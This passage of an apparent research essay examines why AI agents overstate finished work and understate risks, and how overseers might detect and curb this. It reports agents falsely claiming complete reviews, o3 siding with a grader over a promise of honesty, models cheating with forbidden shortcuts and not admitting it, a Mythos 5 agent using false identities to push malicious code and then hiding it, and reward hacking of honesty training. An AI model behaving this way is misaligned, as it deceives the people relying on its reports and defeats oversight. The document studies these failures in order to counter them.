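| Yang and colleagues | Reports with at least one claim that the record contradicts or doesn't support | 37% of reports |
| Zhang, SWE-chat | Severe overselling | 1.8% of sessions |
| Zhang, Transluce's own sessions | Severe overselling | 0.1% of sessions |

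Yang and Zhang both used SWE-chat, so most of the difference between 37% and 1.8% probably comes from what they counted. Yang and colleagues counted inaccurate claims whatever their cause or consequences. For instance, they counted an agent's report that a to-do list had grown from 6 items to 14, when it had grown to 10. Under Zhang's rubric, overselling was severe only if it had serious consequences, such as hiding that untested code had gone live, or if it was flagrant, such as inventing a test result. Claims that the agent seemed to believe were excluded, and missing evidence counted against a severe rating. A second language model then made the strongest case against each severe rating before it became final.

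The tasks also differed. SWE-chat contains whatever developers asked for, whereas Smyth and colleagues designed tasks that required thorough reading, partly because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also knew which files each agent should have read, so they could find every undisclosed gap. Zhang found lies by omission hard to catch because doing so means checking the whole transcript for something that isn't there.

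Even under the same rubric, the rate was more than ten times higher in SWE-chat than in Transluce's own sessions. Differences in users, models and tasks could all contribute to this gap, and the study doesn't separate their effects. None of these figures measures how often agents lie. The 37% includes honest mistakes, and the 1.8% leaves out minor lies and those that couldn't be proven from the transcript.

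### The case for an innocent explanation

Many false reports look like mistakes a hurried person could make. Yang and colleagues examined 339 claims from cases where a user had objected and the agent had conceded. In 69%, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. Only 13 (4%) misstated whether or when the agent had taken an action, or what the action had changed.

In one case, a user reported missing database tables. The agent added calls to create them and said this ensured the tables would exist, but its routine discarded every command because each began with a comment. Another agent merged the requested changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the work to the wrong copy of the project. Both agents had done real work but drew too strong a conclusion from it. A forecast of a 5% risk could be wrong for the same reason if the migration agent found a backup file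 and assumed the backup worked.

However, the way Yang and colleagues found these cases favours this reading. Developers are more likely to notice that software still fails than that the agent never opened a file. An agent that kept denying its error would not have entered the sample.

Ignorance explains the OverclaimBench results less well. Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. If agents were losing track of what they had read, those that had read very little should have made this claim less often. More capable models in the same family should be better at keeping track, but they were no more likely to disclose a gap. Some agents had given parts of the review to subagents (copies of themselves) and may have trusted their reports. But when the researchers prohibited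 delegation, the GPT models still misled in nearly every incomplete review.

Selection during training can explain this pattern without assuming that the agent has any aim. If "I reviewed every file" is a stock phrase that training made common, the agent will use it regardless of how many files it has read. Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen. The training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported, in which case the reward never distinguished doing the work from claiming it. On a longer job, doing the work takes more effort, but claiming to have done it doesn't. Or graders who saw only the final report may have given higher scores to reports that sounded complete.

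OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It reported reducing those claims by giving the model impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled in 94% of their incomplete reviews, so the remedy either did not carry over to long reading tasks or was too weak.

Confident wording could also spread even if the grader ignored it, through the trait hitchhiking that Soubki and colleagues described. Selection might even explain some of the most flagrant reports. In one session rated severe under Zhang's rubric, the agent was supposed to ask a user about design decisions and record the answers. Its question tool was broken and returned a blank reply sixteen times. After each blank reply, the agent named in its private reasoning a choice the user had supposedly made, and it then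 saved these invented choices as the user's decisions. The agent's reasoning matched its report, which looks more like confabulation than a plan to deceive.

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt reached a similar view from working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large, loosely specified tasks, the agents tended to skip parts that were difficult and hard to check, then claim to have finished. When Greenblatt asked whether they had completed all the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they hadn't. This is evidence against ignorance, since the agents could evidently work out the truth, and against strategic deception, since a determined deceiver would be unlikely to admit it when first asked. Greenblatt suspects a mixture of habits and motivated reasoning rather than deliberate sabotage, and hadn't seen Anthropic's models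 tell an obviously intentional lie.

These are one experienced user's observations, and Greenblatt warns that running agents unsupervised on very hard tasks probably makes the problem more common and more visible. One observation also fits reward-seeking. When an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, the agents often made excuses, but they responded readily to even a hint from a human user. Training might have taught them separate habits for the two audiences, or they might have been adjusting their behavior to whoever's judgment seemed to matter.

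### Pleasing the grader or serving the user

If optimism is only a habit, changing what a model believes about its grader should not affect it. Højmark and colleagues tested this with the o3 experiment outlined at the start. A model that tries to please the grader behaves the same as one that tries to serve the user, as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. The researchers therefore had to make a model believe that the grader rewarded something other than what the user wanted.

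The researchers trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what the grader rewards. They didn't state the grader's preference in the prompt because the model might have disbelieved it or recognized a test. The documents didn't describe how AI systems behave, so the model couldn't just imitate a described behavior. When the documents covered only the grader's preference, the model sometimes inferred that everyone else shared it, so the documents for each copy of the model gave the grader and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, opposite preferences.

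Let *R*₁ be how often a behaviour occurs in the copy of the model that believes the grader favours the behaviour and the leadership opposes it. Let *R*₂ be how often it occurs in the copy with the opposite beliefs. If *R*₁ − *R*₂ is positive, the model sides with the grader, and if it is negative, the model sides with the leadership. If the behaviour came only from habit or only from ignorance, the difference would be near zero.

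In one test, o3 had to choose between finishing a coding task and keeping an explicit promise of honesty to its supervisor. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as training went on, and the late version often made its choice explicit in its reasoning.

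The 87% was close to the late model's rate before it had seen any of the documents, so learning that the grader valued finished tasks changed little. Learning that the grader valued honesty nearly eliminated the broken promises. The late model had already been acting much as if graders rewarded completion.

The same tendency appeared in trivial matters, such as whether to write code with single or double quotation marks. The late versions followed the grader's supposed preference more than the early ones did, on average across 14 coding tests. When the documents involved no grader and instead described users and OpenAI's leadership as wanting different things, the preference changed comparatively little over training. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 points.

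Selection without any aim can't explain these differences, because the two copies had the same earlier training and differed only in what the documents had taught them. But the o3 versions had received no safety training, and the effect isn't universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, which has public versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

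No model was asked for a probability in these tests, but the method suggests that a reward-seeking migration agent would report 5% if it believed its grader rewarded approved plans, and 20% if it believed its grader rewarded calibration. A proper scoring rule would keep such an agent honest only where it expected the score to apply.

### What varied training favours

Training a model on a wider range of tasks could encourage reward-seeking, even if developers do it to break bad habits. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) offers a mathematical framework for why traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

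A rough calculation shows why training on more kinds of task can favor reasoning about the grader over task-specific habits. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in one attempt out of 1,000 and otherwise relies on a habit specific to the task, and that both approaches always earn reward. Over 100,000 attempts, training reinforces the reasoning about graders about 100 times. If the attempts are split evenly among 10 kinds of task, training reinforces each habit about 10,000 times, far more than the reasoning about graders. If they are split among 10,000 kinds, it reinforces each habit only about 10 times, but it still reinforces the reasoning about graders about 100 times, and that reasoning is useful on every task.

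In this sketch, the balance shifts at about 1,000 kinds of task, and a strategy that starts out ten times rarer needs ten times as many. The toy model in *Physics of RL* has a similar trade-off, where enough task variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare. Both calculations leave out a good deal, such as habits that carry over between similar tasks.

An optimistic tone could work across many environments. If every grader prefers confident reports, varied training will teach the model to sound confident everywhere, and it won't need to reason about graders. Reward-seeking has an advantage when graders reward different things, such as low risk estimates in some cases and accurate ones in others. Developers who add calibration scores to only part of their training could therefore end up with a model that works out which kind of grader it faces.

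### Falsehoods in pursuit of a goal

Some findings look more like deliberate deception. Digital Trends, summarizing a Reuters investigation, reports that researchers had agents compete for customer contracts in a simulated tender. Agents running on Chinese models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot made at least one false claim in 84% to 88% of the sessions. US models did no better. After the agents had learned from earlier rounds, deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. Since a 20-point rise from 84% or more would exceed 100%, the largest increase must refer to another measure or a lower starting level.

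The high rate alone is weak evidence, because a single false claim was enough to count a whole session, and models may have imitated the exaggerations in human sales material. The increase is stronger evidence. Mistakes should have become rarer with experience, or at least not more common, but an agent that had noticed which claims won contracts would make more of them. The comparison with a migration agent is fairly close, since both gain by making their work look better to whoever decides whether they may do it.

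Agents' answers about their own cheating are less consistent than Greenblatt's experience would suggest. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether several OpenAI models from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6, as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, would take forbidden shortcuts such as looking up existing solutions or bypassing network restrictions. NDTV reported that every model tried to cheat and that the models did not reliably report it when asked. They often admitted what they had done, but more than half the time they did not acknowledge that it was wrong. Admitting to a forbidden act may have worse consequences for a model than admitting to unfinished work, which would explain the difference if the models take those consequences into account.

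The institute also found that the models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. They may have been hiding their intentions, or cheating may have become a habit that needed no reasoning, so the omission doesn't show whether they meant to deceive.

A separate incident at the institute is much harder to explain innocently. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 that took on a cybersecurity challenge with internet access. It researched the people who maintained a real software project, created false identities and pressed one of the maintainers to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new identity. The agent would have had no reason to cover up its activity if it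 hadn't known what it was doing, and a fixed habit of optimistic wording doesn't explain the false identities.

Such behaviour was uncommon even there. The institute found actions outside the intended scope in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of the 19 actions came from Mythos 5. The institute had also switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, and some of its prompts contained errors. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Stokel-Walker, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." The instructions explain the agent's goal but not the cover-up, which the operators had not asked for. By the same logic, a migration agent could deceive the engineer about the risk just to finish the migration it was assigned, without any hidden purpose of its own.

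## How can a biased risk estimate be detected?

The most direct check on an agent's risk estimates is to compare them with actual outcomes. When the risks are large, this takes little data. Suppose the migration agent reports a 5% risk of data loss for each of 30 migrations. If 5% is right, there is only a 1.6% chance that five or more will lose data. If the true risk is 20%, that chance is 74%, so 30 outcomes would usually expose the error.

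Detecting a biased estimate takes far more data when the harm is rare. An agent that claims a 0.1% risk when the true risk is 1% still has a 5% chance of completing 300 migrations without a loss. A single loss wouldn't disprove the claim either, because even if the risk really were 0.1%, at least one loss would occur in 300 migrations about 26% of the time. An overseer who rejects the claim only after two losses would wrongly reject an accurate claim less than 4% of the time, and would catch the agent with a 1% risk 80% of the time. But the same test would catch an agent with a 0.2% risk, double what it claimed, only 12% of the time.

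Confirming a low risk is harder still. If *n* migrations all succeed, the overseer can rule out risks above roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so supporting a claim of 0.1% takes about 3,000 migrations without a loss. If one of them loses data, the total needed rises to about 4,700. An accurate claim would usually fail this test, because an agent whose risk is exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 migrations without a loss. To pass nine times out of ten, an agent would need a risk of about 0.0035%.

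Overseers can learn more from limited data by pooling jobs with different estimates. If the reported risks for a thousand jobs add up to 3 and the reports are accurate, about three jobs should lose data. Twelve or more would lose data less than once in 10,000 times, assuming the losses are independent. If twelve losses all came from the same faulty backup tool, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve.

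### Outcomes that nobody sees

If the company approves only migrations with a reported risk of 10% or less, it has no outcomes against which to check an estimate of 30%. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) model a user with a similar problem, who learns whether an agent can do a task only by delegating it. An agent that expects to fail can report low confidence so that the user doesn't delegate the task and no failure is recorded.

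The company could fill this gap by running a random sample of refused migrations on a copy of the database. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, propose such checks for systems where several AI agents compete for a few places. Each agent's contribution has a fixed chance of being checked, whether or not the system selects it. If the company checks one refused migration in ten, it counts each result ten times when estimating the overall loss rate. That estimate is noisy when checks are sparse. With six agents and a 10% chance of checking each one, Zhou and colleagues found that more than half of the rounds had no check.

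### The plan that looks safest

Even an agent with no tendency to understate risk can look optimistic if the company always picks the plan with the lowest estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis. Suppose the agent drafts ten migration plans, each with a true risk of 20%, and its estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The estimates average about 20%, but the lowest of the ten averages about 12%. For the plans it picks, the company will see an average reported risk of about 12% and losses in about 20% of cases.

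An approval limit has the same effect. If the company approves every plan with an estimate below 15%, the approved estimates will also average about 12%, because only plans with large downward errors are approved. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) describes this bias in online experiments, where companies use the same data to choose a change and to measure its benefit. The bias grows with the noise and the selection threshold.

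The effect shrinks when the plans' true risks differ, because the plan with the lowest true risk is then chosen more often. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), Smith and Winkler gave revised figures for a choice among three options. With noise of 5 points, the chosen plan's estimate would be about 4 points too low if the true risks were equal, 2.7 points too low if they were 5 points apart, and 1 point too low if they were 10 points apart. The original paper had given about 1 point, instead of 2.7, for risks 5 points apart.

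*The optimizer's curse* (2026) explains that it is reasonable to pick the plan that looks best, but a mistake to take its estimate at face value. An agent could avoid this mistake by allowing for noise in its estimates and moving extreme ones toward the usual risk, so that 12% of the plans it rated at 12% lost data. An agent that doesn't do this is miscalibrated, but its miscalibration isn't evidence that reward has lowered its estimates.

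Before accusing the agent of bias, the company should work out how much of the gap selection can explain. It could measure the noise by asking the agent about each plan again in fresh conversations. It could then simulate the choice many times, each time adding noise of that size to plausible true risks, picking the plan with the lowest estimate, and recording how far that estimate falls below the plan's true risk. Statisticians call this a parametric bootstrap. In the ten-plan example, the average shortfall is about 8 percentage points. If the chosen plans have an average estimate of 12% and lose data 20% of the time, selection explains the whole gap. If their average estimate is 5%, selection leaves about 7 points unexplained.

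A Bayesian correction adjusts each estimate instead. If plans have an average risk *m*, their true risks vary with standard deviation τ, and the estimates have noise σ, the corrected version of an estimate *r* is

*m* + (*r* − *m*) × τ²/(τ² + σ²)

With *m* at 20% and both τ and σ at 5 points, an estimate of 12% becomes 16%. If the plans don't really differ, τ is zero and every estimate becomes 20%.

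Both corrections depend on knowing how large the noise is, and asking the agent again doesn't reveal an error it repeats every time, such as misreading the same file. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, an essay about choosing what to fund, objects that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic where the uncertainty is large and poorly understood. The objection seems right for an agent's first attempt at an unfamiliar job, but a company with records of many similar migrations has a reasonable basis for *m* and τ.

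### Changing what the report brings

Outcomes can show that an agent's risk estimates are too low, but not that the agent lowered them to gain something. To test for that, an overseer can keep the task and the evidence the same, change only what the agent stands to gain from its report, and compare the estimates.

For the migration agent, the overseer would save the files, the plan and the agent's notes from just before it states a risk, and restart it from that point several times. In one version, the report affects nothing. In another, a report below 10% gets the plan approved. In a third, a report above 10% gets the agent more time and computing power. An honest agent should give about the same figure each time. If its figure shifts toward the rewarded side of 10% in both the second and third versions, the reward is influencing it. The third version matters because merely mentioning approval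 might make an agent more careful or more confident.

The overseer should also ask the neutral question twice, because a model can give different answers to the same question. The plan has to stay the same throughout, since an agent that writes a new plan for each version of the question may change the true risk.

The test doesn't require outcome data, so it is especially useful for rare harms. If the difference between the two estimates varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, 100 cases are enough to measure the average shift to within about 2 points. For estimates near 0.1%, the overseer would compare ratios instead of differences.

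Zhou and colleagues ran a test of this kind with six agents built on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For each of 200 web searches, every agent first found material and stated how confident it was that the material was relevant. The researchers then held the material and the stated confidence fixed and asked for a final confidence under three conditions. In the first, the final confidence had no effect on the agent's payoff. In the second, the two agents that reported the highest confidence won places and a benefit. In the third, they also received a Brier score.

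| What the report affected | Average shift from neutral | Average distance from the agent's first report | Agents that rose above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 18.5 points | 0% |
| Selection | +21.8 points | 38.7 points | 95.8% |
| Selection and Brier score | +7.0 points | 22.5 points | 51.6% |

The last column covers agents whose first report was too low to win a place. Since the material and the evidence were the same in every condition, ignorance can't explain the 21.8-point rise. The Brier score removed about two thirds of that rise, and the rest fits the earlier derivation for approval limits. In the neutral condition, asking again moved the average report by 18.5 points even though nothing depended on it. Without this comparison, the researchers would have attributed much of that movement to the incentive.

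To rule out ignorance as the cause of false reports, Arghal and colleagues told gpt-oss-120b its exact chance of success on an imaginary task, either 15% or 85%, and rewarded it whenever a simulated user delegated the task. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks with a 15% chance of success. When the researchers raised the weight of the immediate reward from 5% to 65% of the total, the rate of these false reports rose by 15 percentage points, mostly in one jump between 45% and 65%. Their theory predicts such a jump when one failure could make the user stop trusting the agent, but not when the agent's reputation is safe. The rate jumped in both cases, so the model seems to have responded to the reward while misjudging the risk to its reputation.

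When the answer isn't frozen, a change in accuracy can change the measured overconfidence, as happened in their second experiment. The model answered 478 mathematics questions, first in a plain prompt and then inside the delegation game. Its overconfidence doubled from 9.6 to 19.2 points, but only 3.5 points of the increase came from higher stated confidence. The rest came from a 6-point fall in accuracy that the researchers couldn't explain. The reports also became less useful. The average difference in confidence between right and wrong answers fell from 28.5 points to 13.9, and over half of the reports in the game were exactly 100%.

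In both experiments, the prompt told the model that it was "a STRATEGIC agent" and should maximize its payoff. The results therefore show how the model behaves when told to do this, not how it would behave without that instruction. The rate of false high reports on the imaginary tasks also varied from 56% to 86%, depending on how the researchers described the game and asked for the report.

### When the estimate doesn't move

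An estimate that stays the same when the stakes change is harder to interpret than one that shifts, because the model may have ignored the stakes. When Wang and colleagues raised the penalty for wrong answers, the models' stated confidence and their decisions about whether to answer both barely changed, so the models may not have taken the penalty into account. The penalty also applied to the answer and not to the confidence report, so the experiment didn't test whether models lower a risk estimate when they benefit from doing so.

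Models may also fail to work out which report has the highest payoff. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) gave models a menu of possible reports, some honest and some not. When the prompt listed each report's expected payoff, the models almost always picked the one with the highest. When it only described the rule for checking reports, the incentive affected their choices much less. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues found that 75% of agents rose above the cutoff despite the Brier score when they had a tool that calculated the payoff of every possible report, compared with 52% without it. A good test should therefore include a version that states the payoffs. If the estimate changes only in that version, a more capable model might work out the same advantage without being told.

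The wording of the stakes can also change how well a model does the task. In an experiment by Servajean and Servajean, the prompt warned that one of two answers carried a high risk. GPT-5 became less likely to give that answer, as it should. But its ability to detect whether the word "the" had been deleted from a sentence also differed by 41% between a prompt with such a warning and one without. If a warning makes the migration agent read its files more carefully, its risk estimate may change for good reasons.

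A model that recognizes a test may behave well only during the test. Højmark and colleagues give examples in which models took a stated grader preference for a trap. GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. Another model sided with users, reasoning that graders would reward this. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such behavior occurs.

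Teaching models about graders through further training, as in the o3 experiment, is meant to avoid this problem, but it needs its own control. Both sets of training documents lowered the early version of o3's rate of broken promises well below its original level, even the set describing a grader that valued finished tasks over honesty. The researchers suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general. They compared the two retrained copies with each other because comparing just one with the original would have been misleading.

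Even a well-run test will miss a bias that no longer depends on the stakes. If training has made the migration agent report low figures out of habit, it will report 5% in every version of the test.

### A second estimate

An independent estimator can detect such a bias if it doesn't have the same bias. The company could give another model the same files and plan, but not the migration agent's estimate, and ask it to estimate the risk. The second model's reward should not depend on approval. If it estimates 20% and the agent estimates 5%, either could be wrong, so a single disagreement is only a reason to look more closely. An overseer could learn more by checking, as Plosser and Santos did with banks, whether the agent's estimates fall further below the second model's when the agent's reward for approval is larger.

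An estimate can also be obtained without asking a model a question. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) uses as its score the probability that a second model assigns to the words of an agent's action, which works even when the agent's internals are inaccessible. Accepting only the highest-scoring half of actions raised accuracy by 5 to 16 percentage points on three benchmarks. When the researchers planted an error in each run and allowed one check per run, choosing what to check by score led to a repair in 92% of runs on one benchmark and 65% on another, compared with about 40% for random checks. The score can help an engineer decide where to look, but it doesn't show whether a stated risk of 5% should have been 20%.

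Agreement between estimators is weak evidence if they make the same mistakes. On Kaddour and colleagues' programming tasks, models from three companies usually made the same forecast before starting work, and it was usually wrong. Estimators can also agree because they interpret a question the same way. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), panels of five AI experts estimated the average ransom paid after a cyberattack. Their worksheet said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000 on average. In each panel, four of the five gave estimates nearer to $165,000, the average over all victims, while human experts had answered for paying victims only. The models had interpreted the question differently, though reasonably, which explained the apparent disagreement about risk. Once the researchers clarified the question, all the models' first estimates were within 6% of $550,000.

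### Probabilities that contradict each other

An overseer can also look for contradictions within one agent's reports, without running anything. If the migration agent reports a 5% risk of losing any data and an 8% risk of losing data from one particular column, at least one figure is wrong, because the first risk includes the second.

Asking the agent to estimate each part of a risk separately often reveals more. Suppose it estimates a 50% chance that the backup is unusable, a 30% risk of data loss if it is, and a 4% risk if it isn't. The overall risk is then 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 4%, or 17%. If the agent reported an overall risk of 5%, its separate estimates imply a risk more than three times as high. The separate estimates may also be harder to bias, because it is less obvious which answers would get the plan approved.

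An agent's choices can also provide evidence of its risk estimate. An agent that believes the risk is 5% should accept a contract that pays 1 for a successful migration and costs 9 for a failed one, since it would expect to gain 0.5. If it declines, it may privately think the risk is above 10%, or it may dislike gambles. Barkan and colleagues separated these explanations by inferring each model's attitude to risk from its decisions. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), a small pilot with imaginary money, models were right about 99% of the time when they bet 40,000 coins or more, and much less often when they bet very little. Bet size therefore indicated how likely a model was to be right, which a yes-or-no answer would not have shown.

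Contradictions between a model's answers are common even when nothing is at stake, so they are limited evidence of dishonesty. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) asked six models for their confidence that code they had written handled a particular statistical problem, once as a percentage and once as a category. In 331 of 1,260 cases, the model answered "N/A" when asked for a percentage but chose a confidence category when asked for one. That looks like sensitivity to the form of the question rather than dishonesty. Checking for contradictions would also miss an agent that worked out a coherent set of false probabilities before answering.

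### Asking without pressure

The MASK benchmark tests honesty by checking whether a model's answers under pressure contradict its neutral answers. Ren and colleagues wrote more than 1,500 cases, each built around a checkable fact such as the US poverty rate in 2020. For yes-or-no facts, they added two indirect questions to check that the model's neutral answers were consistent. They did not count a case as a lie if those answers disagreed or if the model gave an evasive answer under pressure.

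*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of pressure, which include defending an earlier falsehood, continuing a misleading draft and inventing statistics. Inventing statistics is probably the closest to giving a false risk figure. In early 2025, Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. The automated scoring agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. When Ren and colleagues asked models afterwards whether they had lied, the answers supported the classification.

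Changing a model's activations can make it more honest on this test. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that three steering methods raised the honesty score of Llama-3.3-70B from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. Steering shifts the activations in a direction associated with honest answers but adds no facts about the question, so the model evidently already had much of the information. The gains were smaller for statistics than for known facts.

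An overseer could apply the method to risk by asking for the chance of data loss in several fresh conversations. If these neutral answers are 18%, 20% and 23%, a report of 5% to an engineer who must approve the plan is far outside their range, but a report of 16% is only slightly outside it. The comparison would miss an agent that replied "the risk is manageable", because MASK counts only explicit falsehoods. It would also miss an agent whose training had lowered its neutral estimates along with its reports, as in the strategic delusion that Evans and colleagues described.

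### Looking for the estimate inside the model

Researchers can use probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to look for a risk estimate that the model doesn't state. The meaning of a probe's output depends on what the probe learned to predict.

Sarfati and colleagues trained their probe on outcomes. Such a probe can find information that the model never turned into an estimate. Suppose the migration agent's activations encode that nobody has tested the backup, and the probe has learned from thousands of past migrations that untested backups are associated with a 20% risk. The probe will output 20%. If the agent never connected the untested backup with that risk, its report of 5% is an honest mistake.

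A probe could instead learn to predict the figure the agent gives when nothing depends on it. The overseer would then apply this probe in the changed-stakes test. If the report drops from 20% to 5% when low figures win approval, but the probe still gives 20%, the agent's activations still encode the figure it would have given with nothing at stake. The evidence would be stronger if the report also rose above the probe's figure when high figures win approval. Evidence that the internal figure affects behaviour would also help. For instance, the overseer could steer the activations toward a higher risk and see whether the agent tests the backup more thoroughly.

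Even this gap could have an innocent cause. A prompt about approval may change the activations in ways that were absent from the probe's training data, so the probe's 20% estimate might be wrong. The agent may also have several internal quantities related to risk, and its stated figure may follow its readiness to go ahead. If training taught the agent to write low figures whenever approval comes up, the gap would be real, but the agent might be repeating a learned phrase without trying to mislead the engineer.

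## How can an estimate be kept honest when the system gains from a low one?

Catching the migration agent reporting 5% instead of 20% doesn't remove its incentive to do so. Approval still adds 0.04 to its reward, so training will keep favouring the reports that bring approval. Any remedy can be judged by what the agent still gains from a false report. A calibration reward, for instance, penalises the false figure but leaves the gain from approval in place, so some understatement still increases the agent's reward.

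### Confessions

One remedy is to reward honesty separately from everything else. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which the model gives its answer and is then asked to write a confession. The confession has to list the instructions the answer should have followed, analyse whether it followed each one, and name any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness, accuracy and coverage of uncertainties. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on a test keeps the reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

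OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks meant to provoke misbehaviour. In one, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It labelled its sentences "12" and "18" without getting the counts right, then admitted in the confession that it had failed. Averaged over the tests, the model broke instructions and didn't confess it in 4.4% of cases. That figure depends on both how often the model misbehaved and how often it confessed. If it broke instructions in a fifth of cases, 4.4% would mean that 22% of violations went unconfessed. Nearly all the failures to confess came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Similarly, a migration agent that overlooked the badly formatted column wouldn't know to report it.

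In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to grade both the answers and the confessions. The trained model learned to fool the grader with its answers, which scored higher while their true accuracy fell. Its confessions nevertheless became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI thinks this happened because a true account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than an invented one that convinces the grader. This would also explain why the method works without known correct labels, but a more capable model might find it easy to invent a convincing account too. The training used little computation and data, and OpenAI calls it a proof of concept.

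Siegel and Turpin describe a related method in *Beyond the Black Box* that trains models to mention misleading cues in a prompt, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A. When later training rewarded following such cues, the models still learned to exploit them, but they almost always reported doing so. Like confessions, this method reveals shortcuts but doesn't reduce their use.

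Models can also game a reward for honesty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview did this during training by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. This was one of several signs of reward hacking that led the company to discard three days of training. If the migration agent lists 40 caveats, the untested backup may be one of them, but the engineer won't know that it matters more than the rest.

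### From past conduct to forecasts

A judge can check a confession such as "I didn't test the backup" against the record, because it concerns work already done. An estimate such as "the risk is 5%" has no outcome to be checked against yet, so a judge may reward it for sounding right, as Leng and colleagues' reward models did with answers that stated high confidence.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies a reward with a similar gap. A model receives the reward for claiming that a program is correct, whether or not it is, while the honest alternative succeeds only some of the time. Suppose the alternative is to show an input on which the program fails, success with either response gives a reward of 1, and the model can find such an input for 40% of faulty programs. A model that calls every program correct then receives 1 each time, while a model that is honest about the faulty ones receives 0.4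 on average for them.

As soon as the plan is finished, a judge can grade the part of the migration agent's report that covers what it read, tested and left unchecked. Scoring the reported probability requires known outcomes and a proper scoring rule.

The rewards are also harder to keep separate for a forecast than for a confession. A confession comes too late to stop the work it describes, but a risk estimate is meant to influence what happens next. If a high estimate leads to refusal, the agent loses the reward for finishing the migration, even though nobody penalized the estimate itself.

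Developers could restore the separation during training by running every plan on a copy of the database, whatever the agent forecast. They could then apply the accuracy score only to the words of the forecast and the task reward only to the work, so that the work would get no reward for failing as predicted. However, an agent that has just written a pessimistic forecast may work less carefully, and the score would then reinforce pessimism that had caused the failure it predicted. Asking a copy of the agent for the forecast, and hiding the answer from the working agent, would prevent this. OpenAI's tests of confessions don't show how well any of this would work, because they concerned compliance with instructions, not probabilities.

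### A separate estimator

The company can also have a second model make the estimate instead of the agent, and reward that model only for accuracy. This model gains nothing from approval, so the company can score it honestly by running a few of the refused plans, chosen at random. That scoring method fails for an agent with a stake in the decision. Damani and colleagues' second model suggests that using a separate model can work, at least on familiar questions.

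The second model may lack information that only the acting model has. For question answering, this gap seems to matter little. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama3-70B's answers were right. Because Qwen is the stronger model and may have known more of the answers, the paper repeated the test without showing the answers. It again found little sign that a model knows something special about its own correctness.

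*Masked by Consensus* (2026) points out that such tests can miss private knowledge. If two models tend to get the same questions right, an outsider can predict the other's success by judging its own. The paper therefore also compares models only on questions that one got right and the other got wrong. When a model's activations predicted its own correctness unusually well, they also predicted other models' correctness well, which suggests that the activations held better information in general, not self-knowledge.

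A model may have private information about what it will do, but little about whether it will succeed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own choices helped predict its later behaviour more than explanations by models from other families did. This held in every family tested, including Gemma 3, whose models don't reason in writing before answering. Information about its own behaviour can matter a great deal for a model's risk estimate, since the migration agent, for example, may be about to skip the backup test.

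Much of what an agent knows is in its record, which the company can give to the estimator. But if the estimator's figure decides approval, training will reward the agent for records that lower it. The agent might avoid opening a file that could raise the estimate, or write notes implying that a backup was tested when it wasn't. The estimator should therefore read the original files as well as the agent's notes.

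Blind spots that both models share, like those in Kaddour and colleagues' forecasts, are harder to remove. Scoring the estimator against outcomes would correct only its average estimate. If a fifth of migrations lose data because of a fault the estimator can't recognize, it will learn to report 20% for every migration, like the flat agent.

### Paying for refused plans too

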